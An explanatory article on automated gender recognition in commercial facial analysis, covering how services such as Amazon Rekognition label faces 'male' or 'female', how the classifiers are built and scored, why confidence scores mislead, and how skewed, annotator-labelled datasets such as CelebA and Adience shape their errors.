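# Automated gender recognition in commercial facial analysis: how it works and why it misclassifies people

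## What automated gender recognition is and what it is sold for

Automated gender recognition (AGR) is software that infers a person's gender from data about them. Some systems use the voice or the whole body. The commercial products that researchers have studied most closely use an image of the face and output either "male" or "female". Cloud companies and camera vendors usually sell AGR as part of a larger service that also estimates age and facial expression.

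Amazon Rekognition, an image-analysis service from Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), is a typical case. A customer's program sends a photograph to Rekognition through an API, an interface that lets one program request work from another and receive the result. *Detectanda faces em uma imagem*, a Portuguese-language page of the AWS developer guide, includes a sample reply. The reply gives the position of a box around the face, about 79% of the picture's width and 75% of its height. It estimates the person's age at between 18 and 26 and lists the gender as "Female" with a confidence score of 99.86 out of 100. A confidence score is the number the software attaches to a label to indicate how certain the label is. Rekognition scores each attribute separately, so the same face gets 99.86 for "Female" but only 77.5 for having no beard, and the reply reports both eyeglasses and sunglasses.

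By default, Rekognition returns the box around the face, the position of the eyes, nose and mouth, the tilt of the head and the quality of the image, but not gender. The customer has to request gender by name or request every attribute, according to AWS's *detect-faces*. Rekognition keeps no data from the call, and the customer's program may use the result to count people, choose an advertisement or make a decision about a person. The person in the photograph takes no part in this process and may not know about it.

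### Detection, recognition and analysis

*Facial Recognition Technologies* (Buolamwini, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2020), a primer for general readers, sorts the software into three types by task. Face detection determines whether an image contains a face and produces the box around it. Facial analysis, which includes AGR, describes the face without establishing whose it is. Face recognition establishes whose face it is, either by checking it against one other image, as at a passport gate, or by searching a collection of images for a match. A gender classifier, the trained model that outputs the gender label, can therefore work on a stranger's face, without the earlier image or images that face recognition needs for comparison.

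Vendors and testers separate facial analysis from facial recognition in roughly the same way. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* define facial analysis as detecting a face and extracting attributes from it, such as gender, and treat face comparison and face search as separate functions. In 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) split its long-running test programme for such software into a recognition track and an analysis track. According to NIST's *What's Wrong With This Picture?*, recognition aims to identify a person, while analysis "is concerned with image characterization".

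Press reports often confuse facial analysis, which includes gender labeling, with facial recognition, which identifies people. After an MIT Media Lab study of commercial gender classifiers, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, objected in its *Note to Press* that *The New York Times* had introduced the study with a passage on Amazon's sales of facial recognition to police. ITIF is right on this point, because the error rate for gender labels cannot be used as the error rate for identification, or vice versa. FedScoop, a news site on US government technology, avoided the mistake by setting Amazon's definitions of the two side by side in its report on Rekognition's errors.

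Journalists' confusion over the terms is understandable, because specialists disagree about them too. Buolamwini and her co-authors use "facial recognition technologies" for all three tasks. *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* (Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues, 2020) uses "facial analysis" as the umbrella term and "facial classification" for labelling features such as gender. Anyone reading an audit or a news story therefore has to check which task the software was performing.

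### Sex, gender and what a photograph shows

The field in Amazon's reply is named "Gender", but its values are the usual words for sex. The National Academies' *Measuring Sex, Gender Identity, and Sexual Orientation* (2022), an expert committee's report on how to collect such data in the United States, distinguishes sex from gender. It describes sex as a cluster of bodily traits: genitals, gonads, chromosomes, hormones and secondary sex characteristics. These traits do not always correspond to a single sex, and some can change over a lifetime. Sex assigned at birth is the category, usually female or male, given to a newborn, most often based on the external genitalia.

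Gender also has several parts. Gender identity is a person's own sense of their gender. Gender expression is how they signal gender to others through behaviour and appearance. Perceived gender is the gender an onlooker attributes to them from that appearance, rightly or wrongly. A transgender person's gender identity differs from the sex they were assigned at birth, and a cisgender person's matches it. A non-binary person's gender identity is neither simply man nor simply woman. To misgender someone is to refer to them or classify them as a gender that is not theirs.

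A photograph shows only a person's appearance, such as jaw shape, haircut and any beard or make-up, under particular lighting and from a particular angle. It doesn't show their chromosomes, the sex on their birth record or their gender identity. Software can therefore at most estimate perceived gender, meaning the gender an onlooker would probably assign to the person.

Amazon tells developers in its documentation that Rekognition predicts gender from the physical appearance of a face in a particular image, and that they should not use it to determine anyone's gender identity. It gives the example of a male actor wearing a long-haired wig and earrings for a role, whom the software might label female. Gender identity, appearance and sex assigned at birth match for most people, so a classifier can do well in a test even if nobody has decided which of them it is supposed to measure. A wrong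 label can harm people for whom they don't match.

The National Academies committee recommends that people report their own gender wherever possible and that data collectors not use one of these concepts as a proxy for another. AGR departs from both recommendations. That may matter little when customers use the label for a rough count of passers-by, but a great deal when they use it to control entry.

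### Uses

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Performance of Automated Gender Classification Algorithms* (Ngan and Grother, 2015), NIST's report on a large test of gender classifiers, names most of the uses that vendors and researchers still cite. Some are established businesses, while others are still mostly proposals.

The best-documented use is audience measurement for advertising screens. The owner of a screen in a station or shopping centre wants to tell advertisers who looked at it. Quividi, a Paris company, sells software that uses a video sensor on top of the screen to count the people who look, sort them by gender and age group, and time how long they stay. The company says the process records no images. Quividi had used face detection since 2006 and counted more than two billion faces by 2013, according to Biometric Update's *Amscreen Quividi team up to bring face detection to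 digital advertising*. The company now reports two billion audience impressions a month across 80 countries.

Displays can also use the label to choose what to show a passer-by. The shopping-centre group Klépierre built an "Inspiration Corridor" that worked this way. According to Quividi, its cameras took up to ten seconds to register a visitor's gender, age and style of clothing, and a display then suggested products to match.

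Some sensors are in less obvious places, such as the "smart" snack machines at the University of Waterloo in Canada. After students complained, a report by the provincial privacy regulator, IPC Ontario's *Privacy Complaint PX24-00001* (2025), found that the machines captured identifiable facial images. The software turned each image into a greyscale map and estimated the buyer's gender and age range from it, according to Imprint's *Information watchdog addresses UW responsibility in vending machine privacy violations*. The manufacturer, Invenda Group (2025), replied that the feature existed to produce anonymous audience statistics for advertising and processed each image for only milliseconds. The regulator still counted this as collecting personal information.

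Shop analytics uses much the same equipment for a different customer. A retailer might adjust the ratio of women's to men's products to the mix of people who come in, to take an example from Ngan and Grother. In Canada the property company Cadillac Fairview put cameras into the electronic directories of its shopping malls. OPC, OIPC AB and OIPC BC, the privacy commissioners of Canada, Alberta and British Columbia, investigated this "Anonymous Video Analytics" system jointly. Small, inconspicuous cameras had taken five million images of shoppers, and the software had estimated age and gender from them, as OIPC Alberta's *Cadillac Fairview Collected 5 Million Shoppers’ Images* reports. The company argued that it had collected no personal information because it deleted the images after a brief analysis. The commissioners disagreed, and found that it had not obtained meaningful consent. (They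 also called the software "facial recognition", although estimating age and gender is facial analysis.)

Photo indexing means labeling photos so that people can sort or search them. AWS lists searchable image libraries among the most common uses of Rekognition, and gender is one of the available labels. Ngan and Grother describe a more technical version, which uses gender labels to speed up face recognition. If the gender label for a new face has a high enough confidence score, the system searches only the male or only the female part of the database. If the score is middling, it searches the whole database. A wrong label with a high score would make the system search the part that doesn't contain the matching record.

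Access control is mostly a proposed use. Ngan and Grother mention monitoring gender-restricted areas, and *Towards Design Justice and Gender Perspectives* (Ferreira and Valença, 2026) lists physical access control among its suggested applications. Demographic research is closer to what the vendors recommend. AWS considers gender predictions best suited to aggregate statistics that don't identify individual users, such as the percentage of female users compared with male users.

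### Accuracy, recall and precision

Whether the software is good enough for any of these jobs depends on which errors one counts. Suppose that a gender classifier labels 100 faces, 40 of women and 60 of men, with these invented results:

| | Label "female" | Label "male" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Men | 3 | 57 | 60 |
| Total | 33 | 67 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all faces that get the right label. In this example, the classifier correctly labels 30 women and 57 men out of 100 people, so its accuracy is 87%. Recall is the share of people in one group whom the classifier labels correctly. It is 30 out of 40 for women, or 75%, and 57 out of 60 for men, or 95%. A group's error rate is one minus its recall, which gives 25% for women and 5% for men. Precision is the share of faces given a particular label for which that label is correct. Of the 33 faces labelled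 "female", 30 belong to women, so precision for that label is 91%.

Accuracy and precision both depend on who is in the sample. If the two recall figures stay the same but the crowd changes to 20 women and 80 men, the classifier gets 15 women and 76 men right. Accuracy rises to 91%, although the software is no better at recognising women. The precision of "female" drops to 79%, because 4 of the 19 faces with that label belong to men. Audits therefore report recall or error rates for each group, and a single accuracy figure from a vendor is of little use without knowing whose faces were in the test.

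The same arithmetic affects the aggregate statistics that AWS recommends. In the first crowd, 40% of the people are women, but the software reports 33%. In the second, 20% are women and the software reports 19%. The second figure is nearly right only because men wrongly labelled "female" make up for most of the women the software missed. A count can therefore be close to the truth even when many of the labels in it are wrong, and it can become less accurate when the crowd changes.

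Customers can shift the balance of errors by changing the threshold, the score above which the software assigns a label. A higher threshold generally raises precision and lowers recall. Ngan and Grother give the example of a system that verifies that a person is female. To be right 99% of the time, it would have to reject 10% of actual women. At the time of the MIT study, Amazon advised a threshold of 99% or more for uses where a mistake could harm someone, in guidance quoted by ITIF. This helps only to the extent that the scores are reliable. AWS describes a confidence score as the probability that a prediction is correct, but a classifier can give a score of 99 to labels that are correct much less than 99% of the time.

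The software also sometimes returns no answer for a face. Ngan and Grother left these failures out of their accuracy figures, and they warn that a program that often returns no answer may look better than one that always returns one.

### From laboratory to cloud service

Research on face recognition goes back to the 1960s. Attempts to have a computer tell gender from a face came later, and neural-network experiments around 1990 were among the first. Five companies and one university submitted algorithms to NIST's test in 2012 and 2013. The best, from the Japanese company NEC, correctly labelled 96.5% of nearly a million visa photographs and police mugshots. NEC was also offering North American retailers a service that estimated shoppers' gender and age. During the 2010s, facial analysis went quickly from a research problem to a commercial product, according to Scheuerman and colleagues.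 With cloud APIs, the vendor trained and ran the model, and the customer wrote a few lines of code. Vendors also kept updating the models that customers were using. In March 2019 Amazon released the fifth update to Rekognition since its launch, which included more accurate gender labels, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon launches accuracy enhancements to face analysis features of Rekognition*. By then audits had found large differences in error rates between groups, and some vendors later restricted or withdrew the feature. In 2026 Amazon still sells it, and AWS's *FaceDetail* lists gender among its fields. The Chinese company Megvii also sells it through its Face++ service, but Google has removed gender labels from its Vision AI, as Ferreira and Valença report.

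## How software turns a photograph into "male" or "female"

A dedicated gender classifier is one part of a chain of programs. One program finds the face, another straightens and crops it, and then a neural network, a model made of many layers of simple arithmetic, computes the label. Each program works on the previous one's output, so an early mistake carries through to the label. Vendors publish little about their own chains, but researchers have described enough working classifiers to show the usual design. Image-and-language models, which compare a photograph with written phrases, work differently.

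### Finding the face

Face detection returns a box around each face and a score for how likely the box is to contain one. Rekognition also returns a score for gender, which a customer could confuse with the score for the presence of a face "and not a different object such as a tree", as AWS describes it. If the detector mistakes a tree for a face, a classifier with two options will still label the tree male or female.

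Detectors more often miss faces that are small, turned away or partly covered. For Rekognition, AWS advises that faces measure at least 5% of the image's shorter side, or 45 pixels in a 1600 by 900 image. AWS says it trained its video system on faces larger than 32 pixels. The detector works best on frontal faces, and AWS warns that it may miss others or find them with lower confidence. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition announces updates to its face detection, analysis, and recognition capabilities* (2018) also lists pose among the factors that make detection harder.

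The statistics leave out any face the detector misses. Suppose 100 women and 100 men walk past an advertising screen, and the detector finds 80 of the women and 90 of the men, perhaps because more of the women wear hats. Even if the gender classifier then labeled every detected face correctly, the recorded audience would be 47% women.

Software can also fail on a face after detecting it, when it can't extract what it needs from the image. Ngan and Grother counted how often the algorithms in NIST's 2012–2013 test returned no gender across 951,766 visa photographs and mugshots. Two never failed and most of the others failed on fewer than 1% of the images, but the algorithm from MITRE, a US research organisation, failed on 15.5%, or about 148,000 photographs. Its accuracy of 90.8% excludes those failures, and counting them as errors lowers it to about 77%. Failures were much more common on unusual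 images. NEC's algorithms returned no gender for 87.5% of a set of drawn portraits.

### Aligning, cropping and resizing

Next, the software locates landmarks such as the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth, and uses them to straighten the face. The simplest method rotates the picture until the eyes are level. If one eye is 60 pixels to the right of the other and 20 pixels lower, the line between them slopes by about 18 degrees (the angle whose tangent is 20/60), and the program turns the image back by that amount. More complex methods also stretch the face until its landmarks match standard positions, or use a three-dimensional model to compute how it would look from the front.

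*Understanding and Comparing Deep Neural Networks for Age and Gender Classification* (Lapuschkin, Müller and colleagues, 2017) measured how the choice of method affects accuracy. The study used Adience, a collection of 26,580 everyday photographs of 2,284 people, and several networks, including one from *Age and Gender Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Levi and Hassner, 2015). That network labelled 88.1% of faces correctly when it was trained and tested on stretched faces, but only 81.1% when it was trained on stretched faces and tested on faces that had only been rotated. The people in the pictures were the same, so the seven-point drop came from how the software had prepared the images. Training on both versions raised accuracy to 89.0%. A larger network already trained on a general image collection lost less than two points from the same mismatch.

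Stretching also distorted some faces. The method fitted every face to adult proportions, and Lapuschkin and colleagues found that it gave children's heads uncharacteristic shapes. A misplaced landmark causes a similar problem, because the program then straightens the face around a point that isn't an eye.

The software then crops the picture. A tight crop keeps the area from the eyebrows to the chin, while a looser one adds hair, ears, neck and sometimes a collar. The crop determines which cues the classifier can use. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) at IBM left padding around the face for one classifier and removed all hair for two others. Some services leave the cropping to the customer. Clarifai, a US image-analysis company, required images cropped to the face for its gender and age models when Rondina,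 Vinci and colleagues (2025) tested them in *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome*. A customer who crops more loosely than the vendor did in training creates a mismatch with the training images, similar to the one with alignment.

Finally, the program resizes the crop, because most networks take input of a fixed size. IBM's padded crops measured 128 by 128 pixels, or 49,152 numbers at three colour values per pixel. Enlarging a 45-pixel face to this size nearly triples its width and height in pixels but adds no detail, so a faint moustache that the camera didn't resolve is still missing.

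Poor exposure removes detail in a similar way. A typical image file stores brightness in steps from 0 to 255. In a badly underexposed photograph, most of the face lies close to 0, and the edge of the jaw may differ from the neck by only a step or two, if at all. Brightening the picture spreads out the remaining values but can't restore the ones that have merged. Heavy file compression also removes detail, as Ngan and Grother note. Rekognition reports the brightness and sharpness of each face, and a customer can use these values to discard bad images. The remaining labels may be more reliable, but any count based on them leaves out the people in the discarded images.

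Together, such problems can greatly reduce accuracy. The best algorithm in NIST's test was 96.5% accurate on visa photographs and mugshots, but 90.4% accurate on faces in group pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Many of the Flickr faces were low-resolution, and they also varied in pose, lighting and expression, so the comparison doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

### From pixels to an embedding

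Most published classifiers use a convolutional neural network, which analyzes an image with filters. A filter is a small grid of numbers called weights. The program lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the weight on top of it and adds up the products. It repeats this calculation across the whole image. A filter with positive weights on the left and negative weights on the right, for example, gives large positive or negative results where brightness changes from left to right, such as where dark hair meets a cheek.

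The results form a new grid, a map of where the pattern occurs. A convolutional layer applies many filters at once, and the next layer applies its own filters to the resulting maps. Between some layers, the program shrinks the maps by keeping only the largest value in each small patch. Early layers therefore respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to larger combinations that can correspond to an eyebrow or a hairline. Training sets the weights in the filters, so nobody has to design them by hand.

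Layers that combine values from all over the image turn the last maps into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the face. In 2018, IBM's service offered customers an embedding of 256 numbers, and Muthukumar and colleagues extracted one of 128 numbers from another network. No single number is assigned to a feature such as jaw width or lipstick, although a combination of several may vary with either.

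The embedding lacks any information the earlier steps removed, and it may include details unrelated to the face. Lapuschkin and colleagues traced an age classifier's outputs back to the pixels that contributed to them and found that it sometimes used the background and clothing.

### From an embedding to a label

The final layer reduces the embedding to one number, z. It multiplies each of the embedding's numbers x₁, x₂, … by a weight and adds a constant b:

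z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here a positive z points to "male" and a negative z to "female", though the direction is only a convention. The value can be of any size, so the software converts it into a score between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

When z is 0, p is exactly 0.5. As z rises, p approaches 1 without reaching it, and as z falls, p approaches 0.

A face with z = 1.2 has p = 1/(1 + e^(−1.2)), which is about 1/1.30, or 0.77. Because p is above 0.5, the label is "male", with a confidence of 0.77. A second face has z = −0.1, which gives p = 0.475. The label is "female", and the software reports the confidence for that label, which is 1 − 0.475 = 0.525. A slightly different crop or a little more light could move z from −0.1 to 0.1 and reverse the label.

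The reported confidence is always the larger of p and 1 − p. The two add up to 1, so the larger can't be below 0.5. A result of "Female, 52.5%" is therefore close to the lowest score the system can give any image, including a blank wall, though a customer may take it for weak evidence that the person is a woman. A two-option system also cannot report that neither label fits.

ITIF quotes a 99% threshold from Amazon's documentation. For a "male" label, p reaches 0.99 when z is at least ln(0.99/0.01) = ln 99, or about 4.6. A "female" label with the same confidence requires a z of −4.6 or lower. A customer who applies this threshold gets no usable label for faces between these values, although the software would label all of them if the customer accepted any score. In Amazon's sample reply, the score of 99.86 for "Female" would correspond to a z of about −6.6 if Rekognition uses a sigmoid, which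 Amazon doesn't disclose.

Customers can also set different thresholds for the two labels. NIST asked for scores from 0 (certainly male) to 1 (certainly female), the reverse of the scale above. At a threshold that labelled only 1% of men female, the best of the seven algorithms that supplied such scores failed to label 10% of women female, and the other six failed on between 13% and 31%. Ngan and Grother also suggested accepting a lower score for "female" when the software estimates that a person is old, because the algorithms mislabelled older women more often. The gender label would then depend on the age estimate, which is also uncertain.

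Poorer images tend to move scores towards the middle of the scale, so more faces fail to meet a strict threshold. For NEC's best algorithm, the average score of men rose from 0.07 on the visa photographs and mugshots to 0.17 on pictures from the internet. If the software has several images of the same person, as it does with a camera on an advertising screen, it can combine them. Some of the algorithms in NIST's test made half as many errors with four mugshots of a person as with one.

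### What training rewards

The weights come from training on photographs that already have a label. For each photograph, the program computes p and compares it with the label y, which is 1 for "male" and 0 for "female". It measures the mismatch with a formula called cross-entropy loss:

L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

For the face with p = 0.77, the loss is 0.26 if the label in the training data is "male" and 1.46 if it is "female". A more confident mistake produces a much larger loss, such as 4.6 for a face labelled "female" at p = 0.99. The program then changes all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

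The loss formula contains only the score and the label, so training does not distinguish between cues that come from a person's body, from fashion, or from an accident of how the photographs were collected. Training gives more weight to any visual pattern that is more common under one label than the other, because relying on that pattern lowers the loss.

In an invented example, a training set has 500 photographs labelled "female", of which 400 show long hair, and 500 labelled "male", of which 50 show long hair. A classifier that ignores the images and always gives p = 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69. A classifier that uses only hair length minimises its loss by matching the proportions in the data. It gives long hair a p of 0.11, because 50 of the 450 long-haired people are men, and short hair a p of 0.82, because 450 of the 550 short-haired people are men. This classifier has a much lower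 average loss, 0.42, and loss is the only measure used in training, but it labels all 100 short-haired women "male" with a confidence of 0.82.

A real network combines thousands of cues, and others may outweigh hair. But make-up, earrings and plucked eyebrows can lower the loss in the same way, and Muthukumar and colleagues found signs that their network had learned to use lip and eye make-up. Amazon's example of the actor in a wig, which also appears in AWS's *Gender*, therefore describes an ordinary result of this kind of training.

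Cross-entropy also encourages extreme scores. For a photograph with the right label and z = 4.6, the loss is about 0.01. Doubling z to 9.2 cuts the loss to about 0.0001, even though the label stays the same and the software is no more accurate. When a large network already labels nearly all its training photographs correctly, training can keep lowering the loss by making the scores more extreme.

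### A published classifier in detail

*Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (Krishnan, Almadan and Rattani, 2020) describes several classifiers in enough detail for others to rebuild them. One uses VGG-16, a network from the University of Oxford. It has 13 convolutional layers with filters of 3 by 3 pixels, and it shrinks the layers' output at several points along the way. These are followed by fully connected layers, in which every unit receives all the values from the layer before. The original version of the network has 138 million adjustable numbers.

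Krishnan and colleagues started with a version of the network that had already learned to sort 1.2 million photographs of objects, animals and scenes. They removed its last layer and added three new ones. The first two have 512 units each, so the final embedding is a list of 512 numbers. The third has two outputs, one for each gender. They then continued the training on face photographs with gender labels, which is called fine-tuning. A program called Dlib found and cropped the faces. They used 70% of the training photographs to adjust the weights and held back 30% to check progress. Each adjustment was small (a learning rate of 0.0001), and training could run through the photographs up to 1,000 times but ended early once the results on the held-back faces stopped improving.

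With two outputs, a for "male" and b for "female", the network uses a function called softmax in place of the sigmoid:

p = e^a/(e^a + e^b)

Dividing the top and bottom by e^a gives p = 1/(1 + e^(−(a − b))), which is the sigmoid with z = a − b. The two designs therefore produce the same kind of score, and everything above about thresholds and the minimum of 0.5 applies to both.

This classifier labelled 92% of the held-back faces correctly. The researchers also tried training their networks from random weights and got much lower accuracy. Levi and Hassner's older network did worst. It has only three convolutional layers, the first with filters of 7 by 7 pixels, followed by two layers of 512 units. It averages its scores over five crops of the picture (the four corners and the centre) and their mirror images. It had reached about 87% accuracy on Adience, but it labelled only 65% of the faces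 that Krishnan and colleagues held back correctly, and they dropped it. They don't say why it did so badly. The gap shows that a classifier's published accuracy may not hold for other photographs.

### Confidence and calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right. For example, 90% of the faces it labels with a confidence of 0.9 should have the correct label. To check this, testers sort the predictions into groups with similar confidence, compare the average confidence in each group with the share of correct labels, and average the gaps. The sigmoid doesn't guarantee calibration, because it turns any z into a number between 0 and 1, whether or not that number matches how often the classifier is right.

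*Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) explains that neural networks are typically overconfident, meaning that their scores are higher than their accuracy. A common remedy is temperature scaling, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) describes. After training, the developer divides every z by a constant T, chosen to make the scores fit the results on a separate set of labelled images. With T = 2, a face with z = 4.6 drops to 2.3, and its confidence falls from 0.99 to 0.91, so it no longer passes a 99% threshold. Dividing by a positive number can't change the sign of z, so temperature scaling never changes the label, even when the label is wrong. A single T for everyone may also be too large for some faces and too small for others. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that developers can fit several temperatures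 instead, but need more labelled data to do it.

Good calibration on average can also hide bad calibration for a minority. Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 faces a score of 0.99 and labels 990 of them correctly, so its scores look perfectly calibrated. If 900 of the faces come from one group and it labels 898 of those correctly, then it labels only 92 of the 100 faces from the other group correctly. The error rate for that smaller group is 8%, eight times what the score implies.

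Faces unlike those in the training data are a particular problem because of how the software computes z. The final layer divides the space of possible embeddings into a "male" side and a "female" side, and z grows with the distance from the boundary between them. The score therefore measures how strongly a face shows the cues the network uses, regardless of how many training photographs had similar embeddings. The embedding of a woman with short hair and no make-up, whose features were rare in the training data, can fall far inside the "male" side, giving her a score near 1.

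Muthukumar and colleagues found that in August 2018, IBM's service gave nearly all the darker-skinned women in their test set an extremely high score for one label or the other, including many whom it labelled male. In tests of image classifiers more generally, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that every model's confidence matched its accuracy less closely when the images differed from the training data, even after temperature scaling. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) warns that confident errors in demographic classification can hide differences between groups.

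Rondina and colleagues tested what the 99% threshold does in practice. They collected 200 photographs of people with Down syndrome and 200 of people without it, half male and half female in each group, and sent them to Rekognition and Clarifai. They published their results in the proceedings of a 2023 conference, so the figures describe older versions of both services. These are Rekognition's results:

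| | Correct at any score | Correct with a score of 99 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Males with Down syndrome | 85% | 66% |
| Males without | 94% | 90% |
| Females with Down syndrome | 100% | 95% |
| Females without | 99% | 93% |

The threshold removed 19 correct labels from the 100 males with Down syndrome but only 4 from the other males. About 5% of the males with Down syndrome got a wrong label that still passed the threshold, with a score of 99 or more. If that figure holds for Rekognition alone, about 5 of the 71 labels that passed were wrong, or 7%. If the scores were calibrated, at most 1% would be wrong.

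These numbers are small, and the two groups of photographs came from different sources. All the mislabelled males with Down syndrome were children or adolescents, and NIST had found that software mislabels young boys in general more often than men. Age may therefore explain part of the gap. The confidence scores would still be misleading, because a customer who relies on a score of 99 has no way of knowing that it is less reliable for a boy.

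Confident errors also get past human checks. Amazon lets customers send predictions below a chosen confidence to human reviewers. This works for a face with z = −0.1, but a wrong label with a score of 99 does not reach them. Amazon also lets customers send reviewers a random sample of predictions, which can catch such errors.

### What vendors disclose

Amazon discloses more about how to use Rekognition than about how it works. Its documentation covers file formats, minimum sizes and the fields in the reply. It states that the service uses deep learning (neural networks with many layers) and lists convolutional networks as one type that has worked well in the field. It doesn't specify the type that assigns gender, the number of layers, the size of the crop or the loss function. AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, a reply to an outside audit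 in 2019, adds that the service combines "multiple deep learning models and proprietary data processing" and that customers can't download it for testing. It also describes the technology and training data for facial analysis as completely different from those for face recognition.

AWS also explains confidence scores in two ways. Its FAQs define the score as a probability, but in a section about labels for objects and scenes. The 2019 post, which does cover faces, describes it more loosely as a measure of how much trust the system places in its results. Only the first definition makes a testable claim about calibration, and the post doesn't report how often gender labels with a score of 99 are right.

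Other companies have also disclosed little. In documentation quoted by ITIF, Kairos, a US face-analysis company, told customers that its API compared a photograph "with thousands of other photos", which could describe either training or a search through stored images. DAGER, a commercial system from 2017, reached 91% accuracy on Adience. Its developers credited landmark-based alignment and said they had four million private training images, but Lapuschkin and colleagues complain that they gave no details of the network. In 2018, IBM's API returned a score between 0 and 1 for "male" and used a threshold of 0.5, while the two other commercial classifiers in the MIT study returned no score.

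Muthukumar and colleagues at IBM write that even they could use their company's classifier only through its API, and couldn't see the model's design or inspect its inner layers. They had to build their own network to study which parts of a face affect the label, and it was less accurate than IBM's, especially for women. Explanations from such a substitute may not apply to the commercial product.

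Vendors have commercial reasons to keep their models' designs secret. Knowing which version of a model produced a label would be more useful to customers than a diagram of its layers, which wouldn't show how often the labels are wrong. Rekognition includes the model version in its results for objects and scenes, but AWS lists no such field for the results that contain the gender label. When Amazon improved its gender predictions in November 2018, all customers could use the new version immediately. A shop that compared its October and December visitors might therefore have measured a change in the software.

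## The photographs and labels the systems learn from

Training requires thousands of labelled photographs, so many developers start with datasets that other researchers have published, which outsiders can also inspect. Some datasets also serve as benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare their accuracy. If the training photographs include few people from some group, the classifier may label that group badly, and the errors may go unnoticed if the benchmark also includes few people from that group.

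### Collecting the faces

Researchers made the earliest face datasets by photographing volunteers in a studio, as Scheuerman and colleagues describe. Neural networks need far more pictures, so researchers began to download them in bulk. Celebrity websites offer many photographs of each person, with a name attached. Photo-sharing services such as Flickr show ordinary people in ordinary surroundings. Official sources offer more uniform portraits, such as the 1,270 from parliamentary websites that make up the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark (PPB), a test set for auditing gender classifiers.

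*Diversity in Faces* (Merler, Ratha and colleagues, 2019) describes how IBM researchers reduced 100 million Flickr photographs to about a million faces. They kept colour photographs that were still online under a licence that allowed reuse. One program then detected the faces, and a second located the eyes and other landmarks. The researchers discarded faces that were blurred, turned away from the camera or smaller than 50 by 50 pixels, and those with less than 30 pixels between the eyes. They also discarded any face on which one of the programs failed.

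None of these rules mentions gender or skin colour, and Merler and colleagues expected their dataset to contain roughly the same mix of people as Flickr. The rules can still change that mix, because if the detector misses more faces from one group, fewer of that group's faces reach the dataset. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the MIT study of commercial classifiers, warns that any systematic error in a face detector carries over to the dataset. The makers of IJB-A, a benchmark that NIST released in 2015, selected their images without a face detector to avoid this problem.

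### Who is in the best-known datasets

| Dataset | Size | Source of the photographs | Source of the gender label | Known skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) | 13,233 images of 5,749 people | Web pictures, mostly of celebrities and public figures | Other researchers, after its release | 77.5% male, 83.5% White |
| CelebA | 202,599 images of 10,177 people | Professional photographs of celebrities | A labelling company | 58% female, 86% lighter-skinned |
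| IMDB-WIKI | 523,051 images, most of them of 20,284 film and television celebrities | The film site IMDb and Wikipedia | The person's online profile | Women younger than the men |
| Adience | 26,580 images of 2,284 people | Flickr | Annotators | 86.2% lighter-skinned |
| IJB-A | 5,712 images of 500 people | Pictures of public figures | Buolamwini and Gebru, for their audit | 79.6% lighter-skinned, 59.4% lighter-skinned men |

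These percentages don't all measure the same thing. "White" is a racial category. For Adience and IJB-A, "lighter-skinned" means types I to III on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use. For *Gender Shades*, one of the paper's two authors assigned the types by looking at one picture of each person. The CelebA figures come from a comparison by Merler and colleagues, who caution that "lighter" means different things in different datasets.

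Researchers also disagree about whether to label people by skin type or ethnicity. Buolamwini and Gebru chose skin type because racial categories differ between countries and each covers many skin tones. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026), which adds new labels to an older dataset, uses ethnicity because skin tone in a photograph depends on the lighting. Barack Obama appears to have different skin tones in two of its pictures. WIDER-FAIR has 16,256 labelled images, 45% of them of females. Most of the people are White because most people in the older dataset were.

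IJB-A's makers intended it to be geographically diverse, but only 22 of its 500 people, or 4.4%, are darker-skinned women. If a classifier were tested on one picture of each person and mislabelled only those 22, it would still be 95.6% accurate. Adience is larger, with about 160 darker-skinned women among the 2,194 people whose pictures were clear enough to assess. That is enough for a developer to estimate an error rate for darker-skinned women, but only by reporting their results separately.

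### Labels from annotators

Annotators choose each label by looking at the photograph, so the labels record perceived gender. A classifier trained on these labels learns to predict which one an annotator would choose. It cannot learn that an annotator misjudged someone, because training treats the annotator's label as correct.

CelebA has 40 true-or-false labels for each image, including "Male", "Wearing Lipstick" and "Attractive". It has no label for "Female", so users treat everyone who isn't marked male as a woman. *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2014) says only that "a professional labeling company" did the work. It doesn't explain what instructions the annotators had or whether they saw the name of the person pictured.

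In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022), Wu, Bezold and colleagues had two people independently relabel 1,000 of the images. The two disagreed about "Male" on 23 images, lipstick on 133 and heavy make-up on 181, so gender is one of the easier labels to agree on. Two people then reviewed a larger sample and settled their disagreements by discussion. They judged 4.2% of the "male" labels wrong, but only 0.18% of the others, which means CelebA's annotators had labelled women male much more often than they had labelled men female.

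These error rates, combined with the share of men in CelebA, suggest that about 2% of its gender labels are wrong. Liu and colleagues reported that their classifier agreed with 98% of the labels. A classifier that labelled every face correctly would also score about 98%, and one that scored much higher would have to reproduce some of the annotators' mistakes.

The mistakes also seem to repeat when a photograph appears twice. Wu and colleagues found 5,068 pairs of images in CelebA that show the same photograph of a face, sometimes with different brightness or editing. The gender labels differed in only 12 pairs. If the errors had occurred at random, well over 100 pairs should have differed. Consistency is therefore weak evidence that the labels are right.

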